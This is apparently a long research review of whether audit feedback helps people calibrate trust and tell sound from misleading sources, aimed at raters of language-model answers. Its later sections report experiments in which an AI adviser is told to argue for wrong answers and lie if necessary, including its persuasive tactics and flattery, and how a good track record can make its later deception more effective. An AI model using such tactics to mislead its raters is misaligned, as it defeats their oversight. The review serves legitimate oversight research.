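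Overconfidence in the feedback group averaged 24 percentage points both during feedback and after it stopped. In the group without feedback, it rose from 29 to 38 points. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the second half, and it arose mainly because people without feedback grew more confident as they practised. Seeing the true values seems to have prevented that increase, but it did little to remove existing overconfidence. The benefit lasted for at least another ten forecasts in the same sitting after feedback stopped.

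Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, tested a much larger group of 518 people. Participants saw a grid of letters for half a second, decided whether it contained more Xs or Os, and rated their confidence. About half of them then saw the word "correct" or "wrong". In the first experiment, 443 people completed 330 trials each. In the second, 75 people completed 500 trials a day for seven days. Those who received feedback became no better at telling the grids apart, even after a week. Their confidence ratings also became no better at distinguishing their correct decisions from their mistakes. Feedback did reduce any bias towards one letter, and it improved what Haddara and Rahnev call confidence calibration.

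### Why the studies disagree

The number of trials does not explain the disagreement. In a second experiment with 388 people, Niu and Harvey varied how often participants received feedback during the first ten forecasts. Those who received it twice did about as well as those who received it ten times. Most of the improvement in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study came from the first of 11 sessions, and thousands of trials did not improve discrimination in Haddara and Rahnev's study. People seem to learn quickly that they are wrong more often than they thought, and to learn little more from further feedback.

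Differences in measurement explain more, because "calibration" means something different in almost every paper. Niu and Harvey's calibration score is one minus the Brier score, which mixes calibration with discrimination. Their feedback group averaged 0.71 and the other group 0.65, but a person who said 50% every time would have scored 0.75. Haddara and Rahnev use a correlation across people, which is higher when those who are better at the task are also more confident. A group could score perfectly on this measure while every member was overconfident by 20 points. These differences make the positive results look more alike than they are. They can't fully account for those results, though, since Niu and Harvey also measured overconfidence directly and found a difference between the groups.

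The type of question probably matters most. Niu and Harvey reviewed earlier studies and concluded that outcome feedback tends to help when all the questions are of one kind. In an experiment by Winman and Juslin (1993), people judged which of two causes of death was more common among Swedes. They received feedback on 160 judgments. Their overconfidence disappeared and did not return after the feedback ended, while a group without feedback remained overconfident. Keren (1988) found no such effect with unrelated general-knowledge questions. People can learn their success rate on a series of similar questions because it is fairly stable, but success on a question about rivers is a poor guide to success on one about composers.

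The pattern has exceptions. Subbotin (1996) asked people to compare the sizes of European capitals or countries and found that feedback reduced underconfidence on easy comparisons but did not reduce overconfidence on difficult ones. Zakay (1992) did find an effect with unrelated questions, but only when people answered on a computer instead of on paper, and each group had just ten people.

Difficulty may account for some of the remaining conflict. Hegeman and colleagues cite an earlier study by Petrusic and Baranski against outcome feedback, but Petrusic and Baranski (1997) found that it improved calibration when the task was difficult, though not when it was easy. Stankov and Crawford (1997) found that outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they felt they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel reconcile these results by suggesting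 that being told the right answers helps calibration to the extent that it gives people an accurate idea of how well they are doing, which performance feedback does directly.

If this is correct, a rater who judges one model's answers to similar questions could learn from audits what share of them are false. This would be harder for a rater who moves between medicine, law and programming, because each field has its own error rate. Neither rater would necessarily learn which answers to distrust. Niu and Harvey found that people were more overconfident about countries whose inflation was harder to forecast. Feedback lowered overconfidence by about the same amount at every level of difficulty, so people remained more overconfident about the harder countries.

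The feedback also reduced people's average overestimate of inflation from 0.38 to 0.22 percentage points, but their individual forecasts became more erratic, and their typical error stayed at 0.88. Niu and Harvey think that seeing the true values made inflation seem more volatile, so people varied their forecasts more. Averaging several people's forecasts would remove much of this extra scatter, but not a bias they all shared. Similarly, if audits make individual ratings noisier but less biased, a developer who combines several ratings of each answer could still benefit.

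### A hundred true answers and a cautious AI

In the experiment by Hegeman and colleagues, 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and stated the probability that each cell was a blast. Blasts are immature cells, and an abnormally high number of them indicates cancer. Three specialists had agreed on the type of each cell, and their classification served as the true answer. Participants first judged 100 cells and saw the true type after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw the prediction of an AI system that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they made 180 judgments with no feedback and no AI.

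Three groups saw the AI's predictions in different forms. The first saw its original probabilities, which were less extreme than its accuracy warranted. The second saw these probabilities after the researchers had adjusted them to match the AI's accuracy, which left more than 80% of them either at most 10% or at least 90%. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

During the 100 judgments with true answers, average reliability was between 0.06 and 0.07 in all three groups, and nearly half of all responses were at 10% or below or at 90% or above. Hegeman and colleagues describe the errors with a formula in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

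log-odds of a blast = α × (log-odds the person stated) + β.

If α is 1 and β is 0, stated probabilities are accurate on average. An α below 1 means they are too extreme. The group that would later see the cautious AI had an α of 0.29 and a β of 0.13, so when its average member said 90%, the chance of a blast was about 68%.

In the final test, only the cautious group was better calibrated. Its reliability score fell from 0.063 to 0.041 (lower is better) and its α rose to 0.55, so a stated confidence of 90% now corresponded to about 77% accuracy. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in every group. The cautious group's resolution also improved slightly, but the data do not show that it improved more than in the other groups.

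To find out what the cautious group had learned, the researchers used the formula to correct for general overconfidence in the responses each person gave before and after seeing the AI. If people had learned which cells deserved more doubt, their corrected responses would have separated the two types of cell better after they saw the AI. The improvement was tiny and looked the same in all three groups. People had adopted the AI's general level of caution without learning where to apply it. This exploratory analysis relied on comparing curves by eye, but it agrees with the results for accuracy and resolution.

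The experiment does not isolate the effect of true answers, because all three groups received them and the researchers took no measurements before the feedback began. A group without feedback might have done worse, as in Niu and Harvey's experiment. The two studies may therefore conflict less than they appear to. In both, people who saw the true answer after every judgment remained far too confident, and only Niu and Harvey had a comparison group that could show a benefit. The final test took place in the same session, so the cautious group's improvement may not have lasted.

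The cautious display helped these novices because they were too extreme and it gave them an example of moderation. The same example could worsen calibration in people who were already underconfident, like the analysts on their true-or-false statements.

A developer might not need to teach raters this kind of general correction. The AI system in the experiment was trained on people's probability judgments about cells. Before training it, researchers used the log-odds formula to correct each annotator's probabilities, averaged them for each image, and corrected the averages again. A developer with enough audited answers could correct raters' stated confidence the same way, without giving the raters any feedback. But the correction can't supply information that the raters never had. If they give the same confidence to a sound answer and a misleading one, the formula will change both numbers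 equally. Feedback is therefore more useful when it improves discrimination than when it only teaches raters to lower their confidence in every answer, which software can do for them.

### Weather forecasters and sources that don't argue

Weather forecasters are a common example of professionals who learn calibration on the job. Kelly and Mandel list them with racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as people who receive timely feedback and are very well calibrated. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow soon learns whether it rained, and does so whether the forecast was for rain or dry weather, so the feedback is complete as well as fast. A rater who hears only about false approvals, perhaps weeks later, is in a much worse position to learn.

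Feedback alone may not produce this skill. Stone and Opel say that meteorology provides calibration training, so forecasters may receive summaries of their record as well as daily outcomes. The evidence on forecasters is also more mixed than their reputation suggests. Kelly and Mandel cite the same two studies, from 1980 and 1984, in their list of fields where miscalibration is common and in their list of exceptions.

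Intelligence analysts rarely receive timely or thorough feedback, yet Mandel and Barnes studied more than 2,000 of their forecasts and found that they were underconfident. Related work found that underconfidence was strongest where analysts were likely to face the most pressure to justify their judgments. Raters who expect a penalty for each false approval might become too cautious for the same reason, regardless of the audit feedback they receive on their accuracy.

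Another difference between the weather and a language model is that the model can argue for its answer. In these training studies, nobody selected the evidence to win a participant's approval. Some slides, cells and countries were harder to judge than others, but no source that gained from being believed had made them so. When people were too confident about such material, lowering their confidence in all their answers was often a reasonable correction. The studies therefore cannot show whether feedback teaches people to discount persuasive evidence while continuing to trust sound evidence.

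Niu and Harvey report that critics in the 1990s thought early quiz studies had exaggerated overconfidence by including too many questions whose obvious answer was wrong. When researchers drew questions at random from a whole category, overconfidence shrank greatly. Training a model on rater approval could similarly expose raters to too many wrong answers that look right, since it favours answers that look right to them whether or not they are.

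Arkes and colleagues (1987) tested feedback on deceptive questions like these. Participants first answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard, and half of them then learned the right answers. On 30 further questions, people who had received no feedback were overconfident, while those who had received it tended slightly towards underconfidence. Lowering confidence on every question would produce this result, so average confidence can't be used to tell whether people had also learned to recognise deceptively easy questions. Testing that requires a source that misleads people on some questions and helps them on others.

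## Laboratory tasks with misleading sources

In some laboratory tasks, researchers know exactly when a source is misleading people, so they can test whether people learn to doubt misleading evidence in particular or lose trust in everything. These tasks are much simpler than judging a language model's answer, and participants usually get far more feedback than a rater would.

### Reading silence as bad news

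*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) studied a source that couldn't lie but could withhold information. In each of 45 rounds, a computer showed one participant, the sender, a secret whole number from 1 to 5. The sender either reported it truthfully or said nothing. Another participant, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. Everyone knew these rules and knew that the five numbers were equally likely.

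Laboratory tasks in which a source can withhold bad news are the closest match to selectively chosen evidence. When a model's output quotes only the favourable half of a passage, everything in the output may be true, and the rater has to work out what the missing half might contain.

In theory, receivers should respond to silence by guessing 1. A sender with a 5 will always report it, because silence can only lead to a lower guess. Receivers can then infer that a silent sender has at most a 4. This gives a sender with a 4 a reason to report, since receivers can't tell a silent sender with a 4 from one with a 1, 2 or 3. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, until only a sender with a 1 has nothing to gain by reporting. Economists call this process unravelling, and it depends on everyone reasoning this way.

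Actual senders came fairly close to this. They reported more than 90% of 4s and 5s and about 80% of 3s, but only 42% to 50% of 2s and 11% of 1s. The numbers they withheld averaged between 1.7 and 1.8, so a withheld number was usually low, though not always a 1. Receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.25 on average when the number was withheld.

The 324 participants belonged to three groups. One group received feedback after every round, including the secret number and their own earnings. The other two received none. The table gives the average guess when senders stayed silent, followed by the average number they had withheld.

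| Group | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 | Rounds 31–45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, same role throughout | 2.33 / 1.81 | 2.21 / 1.78 | 2.18 / 1.59 |
| No feedback, roles vary | 2.46 / 1.88 | 2.25 / 1.83 | 2.09 / 1.67 |
| Feedback, roles vary | 2.19 / 1.90 | 1.90 / 1.62 | 1.50 / 1.46 |

With feedback, the gap between receivers' guesses and the truth shrank from 0.30 to 0.03. Without it, receivers still guessed at least 0.4 too high in the last 15 rounds. Playing the sender in some rounds hardly helped, even though participants who withheld low numbers themselves could have realised that others would do the same. Higher pay didn't help either. When Jin and colleagues offered one group without feedback ten times the usual payment for a final guess, receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings as before.

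Receivers who got feedback learned to discount silence but still trusted reports. When a sender reported a 5, they guessed 4.97 on average, while receivers in the other groups guessed 4.83 and 4.71. Their task was easier than a rater's, because the rules guaranteed that every report was true. Receivers could also see from an empty space on the screen that the sender had withheld something, whereas a quotation that stops too early may look complete.

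Receivers with feedback learned to guess well but misjudged how senders behaved. When Jin and colleagues asked after the last round how often senders had reported each number, the feedback group estimated 32% for 2s, when the true figure was 50%. If senders had hidden that many 2s, the unreported numbers would have been higher on average than they were. Receivers seem to have lowered their guesses because earlier ones had proved too high. A rater could similarly learn how much to doubt a certain kind of answer without understanding why it misleads, and would then be poorly prepared for a new version of the model.

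Senders reported 2s somewhat more often in the feedback group, which fits the theoretical result that a more demanding audience can get better evidence from a source. The experiment doesn't show whether receivers would have stayed sceptical after feedback stopped, because the feedback group received it until the end.

### A confident first answer

People may learn less from feedback when they already have an explanation they trust. Esponda and colleagues tested this with a well-known probability problem. Participants learned that 15 of 100 projects were successes and that a test gave the right result 80% of the time. They then stated the chance that a randomly chosen project was a success if its test was positive. On average, the test is positive for 12 of the 15 successes and 17 of the 85 failures, so the right answer is 12 out of 29, or 41%.

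More than half of the participants answered 80%, a mistake known as base-rate neglect. They considered how accurate the test was but not how rare successes were. A rater makes a similar mistake if they judge an answer by how convincing its support is and ignore how often the model gets such questions wrong.

Participants repeated the task for 200 rounds. In each round they saw a new project's test result and whether the project succeeded, and the screen kept a record of all earlier results. A control group got the same kind of feedback but was never told the 15% and 80% figures. In other versions, the researchers told participants that their first answer was wrong or gave them a running summary of past results.

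| Version | Average answer at round 200 (correct answer: 41%) |
|---|---|
| Participants know both figures | 54% |
| Same, and learn that their first answer was wrong | 43% |
| Same as the first version, with a running summary | 44% |
| Participants know neither figure | 46% |
| Same, with a running summary | 41% |

People who had enough information to calculate the right answer ended up further from it than a control group that had to rely on experience. The difference came from those who began by neglecting the base rate. The others who had the information did about as well as the control group.

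Overconfidence seems to have been the main obstacle. Telling people that their first answer was wrong, without giving them the right one, nearly eliminated the error by round 200. People who had started out neglecting base rates then learned about as well as the others, so they could use the feedback once they had a reason to.

To measure interest in the feedback, Esponda and colleagues let some participants fix their answers for all remaining rounds, though doing so didn't let them leave early. Of those who knew the two figures, half chose to see more than 20 rounds of results and 4% saw all 200. Of those who didn't know them, 94% saw more than 20 rounds and 31% saw all 200. Some who knew the figures may have stopped early because they needed less feedback, but others stopped while their answers were still wrong.

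The researchers also used a model of learning to separate confidence from attention. In this model, a person's answer after n observations is

(η × p₀ + σn × f) / (η + σn),

where p₀ is their first answer and f is the frequency they have observed. The number η measures confidence, as if the first answer rested on η earlier observations. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures attention. For answers about positive tests, η was 4.2 for people who knew the figures and 2.2 for the control group, while σ was 0.10 and 0.18. The average participant saw 59 positive tests. At these levels of attention, the tests influenced people who knew the figures only as much as six fully noticed results would have, compared with about eleven for the control group. These estimates assume that people who saw the running summary paid full attention to it.

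A second problem, about voting, produced a similar result. Participants voted for either a sure $6 or an option that looked risky. The risky-looking option was better because, given how a computer player voted, choosing it always paid $6 or $10. After about 100 rounds with feedback, 57% of those who knew the full rules voted for it, compared with 75% of those who didn't know the amounts or how the computer voted. People given a more complicated description of the full rules were less sure of their first choice, and 70% ended up voting for the better option.

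In the original experiment, some of the learning carried over to new material. Participants in the first version, who had known the figures, and the control group, who had not, eventually saw processed results, and nearly all of them reached about the right answer. Both groups were then given a new problem and told that 95% of projects were successes and that the test was right 85% of the time. About 25% of the first group showed base-rate neglect, compared with 47% of the control group. But after a negative test, the first group's average answer was 41%, far below the correct 77%.

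### Audit results one at a time or in summary

The running summary in Esponda and colleagues' experiment was a small table of test results and outcomes. It showed the share of positive tests that had turned out to be successes, which was the number participants had to estimate. Every 20 rounds, participants had to copy the percentages from the screen, so they couldn't ignore them entirely.

Jin and colleagues had less success with a summary. After 45 rounds, they gave some participants a table showing how often all the senders in the session had reported and withheld each number. Everyone then played five more rounds. Among those who had received no earlier feedback, the average guess after silence was 2.13 before the summary and 2.17 after it, while the average withheld number stayed close to 1.6. The summary may not have helped because participants saw it only once and had to calculate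 the right guess from it themselves.

A developer could therefore show raters a summary such as "12 of your 40 audited approvals with a quotation were false", next to the same figure for approvals without a quotation. A single figure for all approvals would encourage raters to reduce their trust equally whether or not there was a quotation. The developer would also have to choose the right categories, because a summary by subject might hide a problem with quotations. A summary can't make up for too few audits, since with only five results, each one changes the percentage by 20 points.

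Individual results are still useful because they let raters see what was wrong with a particular answer. They may also reduce misplaced confidence if raters see some of their own false approvals early. But one false approval is weaker evidence of a bad method than the message in Esponda and colleagues' experiment, because even a good rater will approve some wrong answers.

### How strong the counterevidence must be

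The way feedback presents a mistake can also affect whether people connect it to the source. In *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, Blakey, Melis and colleagues (2025) showed 120 university students videos of people indicating which of two places hid a reward. One informant was always right, and another was right only half the time. The students chose a place after each video, over 44 trials that also included a third person who was always right.

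Half of the students received weak feedback, in which the reward appeared if they chose correctly and nothing happened if they didn't. The other half received strong feedback. They saw a tick for a correct choice and a cross for a wrong one, and after a cross the reward appeared in the other place. Since there were only two places, both groups could work out where the reward had been.

Strong feedback made students less likely to follow the unreliable informant, and Blakey and colleagues estimate that two or three misleading trials were enough. Students with strong and weak feedback followed the reliable informant equally often, so strong feedback helped them tell the informants apart rather than lowering their trust in both. By the researchers' criteria, 20 of the 60 students with strong feedback clearly distinguished between the informants during these trials, compared with five of the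 60 with weak feedback.

Blakey and colleagues had previously tried a similar task with two-year-old children, dogs and pigs. When the informants began to indicate places in a new way, the children and animals followed both informants less. The children and animals may have concluded that neither informant was reliable, or they may just have become unsure what to do. The adults received stronger feedback, but they were also far better able to reason about it, so the comparison doesn't show that stronger feedback alone prevents general distrust.

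Some adults may have noticed which informant was reliable without acting on it. With strong feedback, 28 students continued to follow both informants, but when they later had to choose between the two, they chose the reliable one in an average of 3.79 of six trials, compared with three expected by chance. Ignoring the unreliable informant earlier would not have helped them, because following that informant and choosing at random were each right half the time. A rater might likewise notice that some evidence is weak but continue to approve answers that contain it, because checking takes time and rejecting them seems no better than guessing.

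The experiment suggests that audits will teach raters more by showing the right answer and marking the approval as wrong than by lowering a score or withholding a bonus. But the strong feedback combined several signals, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered. The students could also recognise the unreliable informant by her face and shirt, whereas raters often receive sound and misleading answers from the same model and have to tell them apart using only the answers.

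### When the feedback may be false

Auditors make mistakes too, and raters may doubt their verdicts. Two online experiments examined how people learn when feedback may be false. In the larger one, 204 people chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. One of three computer agents reported whether they had won, and they never saw the actual result. Star ratings showed how far they could trust each agent. The three-star agent's reports were always true, the two-star agent's were true 75% of the time and the one-star agent's 50%.

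Participants correctly learned most from the three-star agent and least from the one-star agent, but they should have learned nothing from the one-star agent, because its reports were no better than chance. They were about five percentage points more likely to choose the same machine again after good news from this agent than after bad news. Participants were told that the agent was 50% accurate but not that this made its reports worthless, and they had to track three pairs of machines at once. In the smaller experiment, 104 people dealt with one pair at a time and showed no such effect, so mental load may be part of the explanation.

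People didn't trust the truthful agent less when liars were present. Its feedback influenced them more when the previous report about the same pair had come from the one-star agent. They also learned more from the truthful agent than an ideal learner would have. If this applies to raters, a few unreliable audits need not make them ignore reliable ones, as long as they can tell which are which. The star ratings made this easy, but language models' answers rarely come with such accurate labels.

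People also gave more weight to good news. In the larger experiment, they learned from the two less reliable agents when those agents reported a win, but showed no clear sign of learning from reported losses. A habit of repeating earlier choices could explain some of this pattern, but probably not all of it. Raters who doubt the auditors might similarly accept results that confirm their approvals and dismiss those that don't. Developers could reduce this risk by showing raters the evidence behind each verdict.

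### Outcomes that people never see

In the voting experiment by Esponda and colleagues, a participant who always voted for the sure $6 would have received $6 every time and might never have discovered that the other option was better. The researchers therefore showed everyone the earnings of other participants who had voted each way. Many real decisions have the same problem. Raters, for example, get no feedback on their rejections when auditors check only approvals.

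People seem to fill in these unseen outcomes with the ones they expect. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) compared people who learned the outcome of every case with people who received feedback only on some of their decisions. Selective feedback did not make later decisions worse. The researchers proposed that when an outcome is missing, people remember the one they expected much as if they had seen it. Henriksson, Elwin and Juslin (2010) found further support in three experiments, using a mathematical model of memory.

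This habit could mislead the rater in the 1,000-answer example, who approves 840 answers, 120 of them wrong, and rejects 160, 80 of them wrong. Suppose auditors report the truth about every approval and nothing about the rejections. A rater who assumes that all 160 rejected answers were wrong will think the model made 280 mistakes, when it made 200, and that they judged 880 answers correctly, when they judged 800 correctly.

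This is the opposite of the error described in the theory section, where a rater who generalised from approvals alone overestimated the model. In both cases, the rater lacks information about rejected answers, and the direction of the error depends on what the rater assumes about those answers.

Filling in missing outcomes works well for people whose expectations are mostly right, which may be why selective feedback did so little harm in the experiments. It is riskier for a rater who has adopted a bad rule. If they reject every answer with a quotation and assume each rejection was correct, they will accumulate memories that seem to support the rule.

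### Training people to detect lies

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 30 studies on training people to tell honest statements from deceptive ones. Training improved overall accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. In studies that measured accuracy separately for lies and truths, training improved it by about 0.4 standard deviations for lies but hardly at all for truths.

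Trainees' accuracy on truths did not fall, which suggests that they got somewhat better at telling lies from truths rather than only becoming more suspicious of everyone. They caught more lies and wrongly doubted roughly as many truths as before, so they probably also called more statements lies overall.

Courses on cues in what people say had larger effects than courses on body language or tone of voice, and training based on feedback had only a small effect. This fits Stone and Opel's finding that a lecture on art history improved discrimination, while showing students their own record did not. Courses that taught signs of honesty instead of signs of deception improved accuracy only on truths. Training for raters might therefore need to cover signs of both sound and misleading support.

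## Experiments with AI advisers that argue for wrong answers

Jones and colleagues studied a situation similar to a rater's, in which a language model argues for a series of answers and the person learns after each one whether it was right. In the second of their four experiments, no participants saw the right answers, and in the third only some did, which makes it possible to tell what effect the feedback had.

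### Four conversations and a test

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when somebody moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). The students got 49% of the questions right, about the same as if they had guessed. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0%, for a pure guess, to 100%.

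Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. For each question, the researchers assigned it one of the two answers and told it to persuade the student that this answer was correct, lying if necessary. They told students only that the adviser "may not always be correct".

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It argued for the right answer every time with one group of students, half the time with another and never with a third. Each student had originally answered all four questions confidently, getting two right and two wrong, and the adviser agreed with the student's original answer on two of them. After each conversation, the student gave an updated answer and then saw the correct one.

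The fifth conversation tested how much the student now relied on the adviser. It covered a question the student had been unsure about (average confidence was 21%), and the adviser always argued against the student's answer. The adviser was right for about half of the students, whatever its earlier record. The main measure was the share of students who switched to the adviser's answer. Jones and colleagues estimated that 40% would have switched by chance, since people who are unsure sometimes change their minds anyway.

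### What feedback changed

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students, who never saw the correct answers. The table shows how many switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Adviser's record | With feedback (Experiment 1) | Without feedback (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

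Without feedback, an adviser was equally persuasive whether it had been right or wrong four times in a row, but with feedback the difference was 34 percentage points.

The two experiments took place at different times, so the students might have differed in other ways. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore chose at random which of 420 students would get feedback. They also made the final test harder for the adviser by making the last question the one the student had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer to this question. Half of the students had conversations with the adviser, and the other half saw only a one-line hint giving its answer. The researchers left out the adviser that was right half the time.

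| Form of advice and record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right before | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong before | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, always right before | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, always wrong before | 6% | 16% |

Feedback again made people respond to the adviser's record. Without it, the always-wrong adviser did slightly better in conversation than the always-right one, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

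Feedback also increased reliance on the adviser that had been right. Among students who had talked to it and seen the results, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of those without feedback. By a rough calculation, this difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. That fits the first two experiments, where reliance was already near 90% without feedback and had little room to rise. But in the third experiment, where reliance started lower, feedback seems to have raised it. Accurate audits of a source's early answers can therefore make its first serious deception more effective, much as in Sobel's account of an adviser who builds a reputation and then exploits it.

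The students were also learning about their own judgment. They had felt sure of their answers to the first four questions, but two were wrong by design. They then learned this and saw that the adviser had got all four right, which gave them good reason to defer to it on the fifth. Raters likewise learn about both the model and their own judgment from audit results, and these experiments can't separate the two effects.

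Students without feedback detected some of the bad advice. In the first conversation of the second experiment, the adviser persuaded 88% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 54% when it was wrong. In the exit survey, students who had the always-wrong adviser also rated it as mistaken more often than students rated the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But resisting some wrong answers didn't make students rely on the adviser any less in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. If so, an audit might help partly by confirming a suspicion the rater already has.

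### Advice with no argument to judge

The hints were labeled as coming from an AI assistant and consisted of "The correct answer is:" followed by one of the two options. They gave students no reasoning to assess, so when feedback made students follow a previously wrong adviser less than a previously right one (6% against 25%), they must have been responding to the source.

Conversations were more persuasive than hints overall, but the adviser's record had a similar effect in both. With feedback, the odds that a student followed the always-right adviser were about eight times the odds for the always-wrong one in conversation, and about five times with hints. The data don't show a reliable difference between these ratios. The record had a larger effect on the change in students' confidence in conversation (37 points, against 18 with hints), but this difference was barely significant.

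The simplest explanation is that students learned how often the adviser was right and adjusted their reliance to match. They may also have learned something about its arguments, although the main result can be explained without this. Each of the eight groups had between 39 and 61 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect from such learning.

### Less reliance, but no better answers

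The third experiment can't show whether students had learned to recognise bad arguments, because the adviser was always wrong in the last conversation. A student who had stopped believing anything it said would do as well as one who saw the flaw in its reasoning. The first experiment is a better test because the adviser was right in about half of the final conversations.

It always disagreed with the student at that point, so the student ended up with the correct answer either by switching when the adviser was right or by refusing to switch when it was wrong. If each case is equally common,

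final accuracy = 50% + (T − F)/2,

where T is the percentage of students who switched when the adviser was right and F is the percentage who switched when it was wrong. The overall level of reliance cancels out. Students who always follow the adviser get half of the questions right, and so do students who never follow it. They can only do better by telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

In the first experiment, T was 76% and F was 82%, which gives an accuracy of 47% after the conversation, compared with 51% before it. Students who had seen the adviser fail were more reluctant to follow it, but discussing the question did not make the students as a group more accurate.

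The published totals are also enough to work out roughly what happened with each adviser. The last row is approximate because several combinations of numbers would fit.

| Adviser's record, with feedback | Switched when it was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 94% | 96% |
| Right half the time | 87% | 71% |
| Always wrong | half or fewer | about three quarters |

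Students seem to have become most sceptical of the always-wrong adviser when it was finally right. If they had simply trusted it less whatever it argued, both percentages in the last row would have fallen by similar amounts. The researchers' analysis of confidence supports this interpretation, since the advantage of true advice over false was 37 points smaller with this adviser than with the half-right one, a statistically significant difference. However, the last row describes only 36 students, and Jones and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons. It is safer to conclude that four corrections didn't teach students to notice when the adviser had switched to arguing for the right answer.

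They may have had little reason to try. When a question has two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because the other answer must be correct. Students who had worked this out would have rejected the adviser's answer on the fifth question without considering its argument.

A reasonable person could also have followed an adviser after four errors in a row, as 61% of students did. After four false answers, the ideal learner who started from Beta(1, 9) in the theory section would still expect the adviser to be right 64% of the time. A confidence of 21% on the students' scale corresponds to a 60% chance of being right, so the adviser would still seem slightly more reliable than the student's own answer. Some of the remaining reliance could therefore come from a favourable first impression and a very short record.

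### When people can tell good advice from bad

Under some conditions, people did distinguish true advice from false. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which an AI adviser disagreed with the participant and its record did not indicate whether it was right this time. The adviser persuaded 81% of people when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. The estimated gap was about one percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident.

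Nearly all of this gap came from people who were confidently right and kept their answers. They needed a conversation to do this, since students without feedback in the third experiment followed wrong hints slightly more often than right ones. Discussion seems to have helped people use what they already knew. A rater who is unsure about a question has less knowledge to draw on, and that is when persuasive evidence matters most. Confidence is also a poor guide to who has this knowledge, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

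The arguments contained features that a person could in principle learn to use to tell when an adviser was arguing for a wrong answer. Jones and colleagues had a language model label the tactics in every conversation. AI advisers used mathematics and general scientific principles more often when they argued for right answers. When they argued for wrong ones, they more often began by validating the participant's view, with phrases such as "I get why you'd think that, but". These tactics differed only in frequency, however, and a person would need far more than four conversations to notice the differences.

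Advisers who complimented people on their reasoning in the first message were more likely to persuade them, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. But the researchers did not link flattery to either true or false answers, so distrusting compliments would not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The link between flattery and persuasion is a correlation, and the researchers say an experiment with random assignment would have to confirm it.

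### An adviser that is right half the time

Of the three advisers, the one with a mixed record is most like a real language model, because it gives both right and wrong answers in the same manner. The effect of feedback is also least certain for this adviser. In the final conversation, it persuaded 80% of students with feedback and 88% without, a difference that chance could explain. These figures come from the two experiments that ran at different times, and the randomised experiment did not include this adviser.

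It returned in the fourth experiment, which recruited 386 adults online and used GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, as the adviser. The final question now came from the same pool as the earlier ones, so people started out about 90% confident in their answer. In the final conversation, the half-right adviser persuaded 55% of those who talked to it, compared with 90% for the always-right one. The half-right adviser had persuaded 74% in its first conversation, before it had any record, so two errors in four answers seem to have reduced its influence considerably. Everyone received feedback, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline was due to seeing the results.

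An adviser that gets two of four two-option questions right has done no better than chance, so people who see that record have to judge the argument itself. Some evidence suggests that they did. In the first experiment, students switched more often when this adviser was right (87%) than when it was wrong (71%), but with only about 20 students on each side, the gap could easily be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, the two kinds of AI adviser together persuaded 78% of people when right and 63% when wrong, a difference that also fell just short of significance. These people had been very sure of their original answers, and that confidence alone would be expected to produce a gap of about this size, without any learning from feedback.

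Most models that raters judge are right more than half the time, which makes their errors harder to learn from. If a model is right 80% of the time, four random audits will reveal no errors in 41% of cases, and the rater will have seen the same audit results as someone whose adviser was always right.

### People as advisers

In the fourth experiment, some of the advisers were other participants, who had answered the same questions and then argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Nobody was told whether their adviser was a person or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly guessed that it was an AI. The table shows how often people switched in the final conversation.

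| | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always right before | 90% | 51% |
| Right half the time before | 55% | 45% |
| Right in the final conversation | 78% | 65% |
| Wrong in the final conversation | 63% | 33% |

A good record made the AI much more persuasive but made little difference for human advisers, whose persuasiveness depended mainly on whether their answer was true. By the formula above, participants were about 66% accurate on the final question after conversations with people and about 58% accurate after conversations with the AI. The difference between the two truth gaps (32 points for human advisers and 15 for the AI) is not statistically significant, so the results do not establish that people can tell when a human adviser is wrong but not when an AI is.

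The conversations may explain why human advisers got less credit for being right. When they argued for correct answers, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as the claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5 did so in about 5%. People who later learned that such an adviser had been right might still have remembered a bad explanation. Human advisers also lied unconvincingly, persuading only 26% of people when they argued for a false answer that they had rejected at the start.

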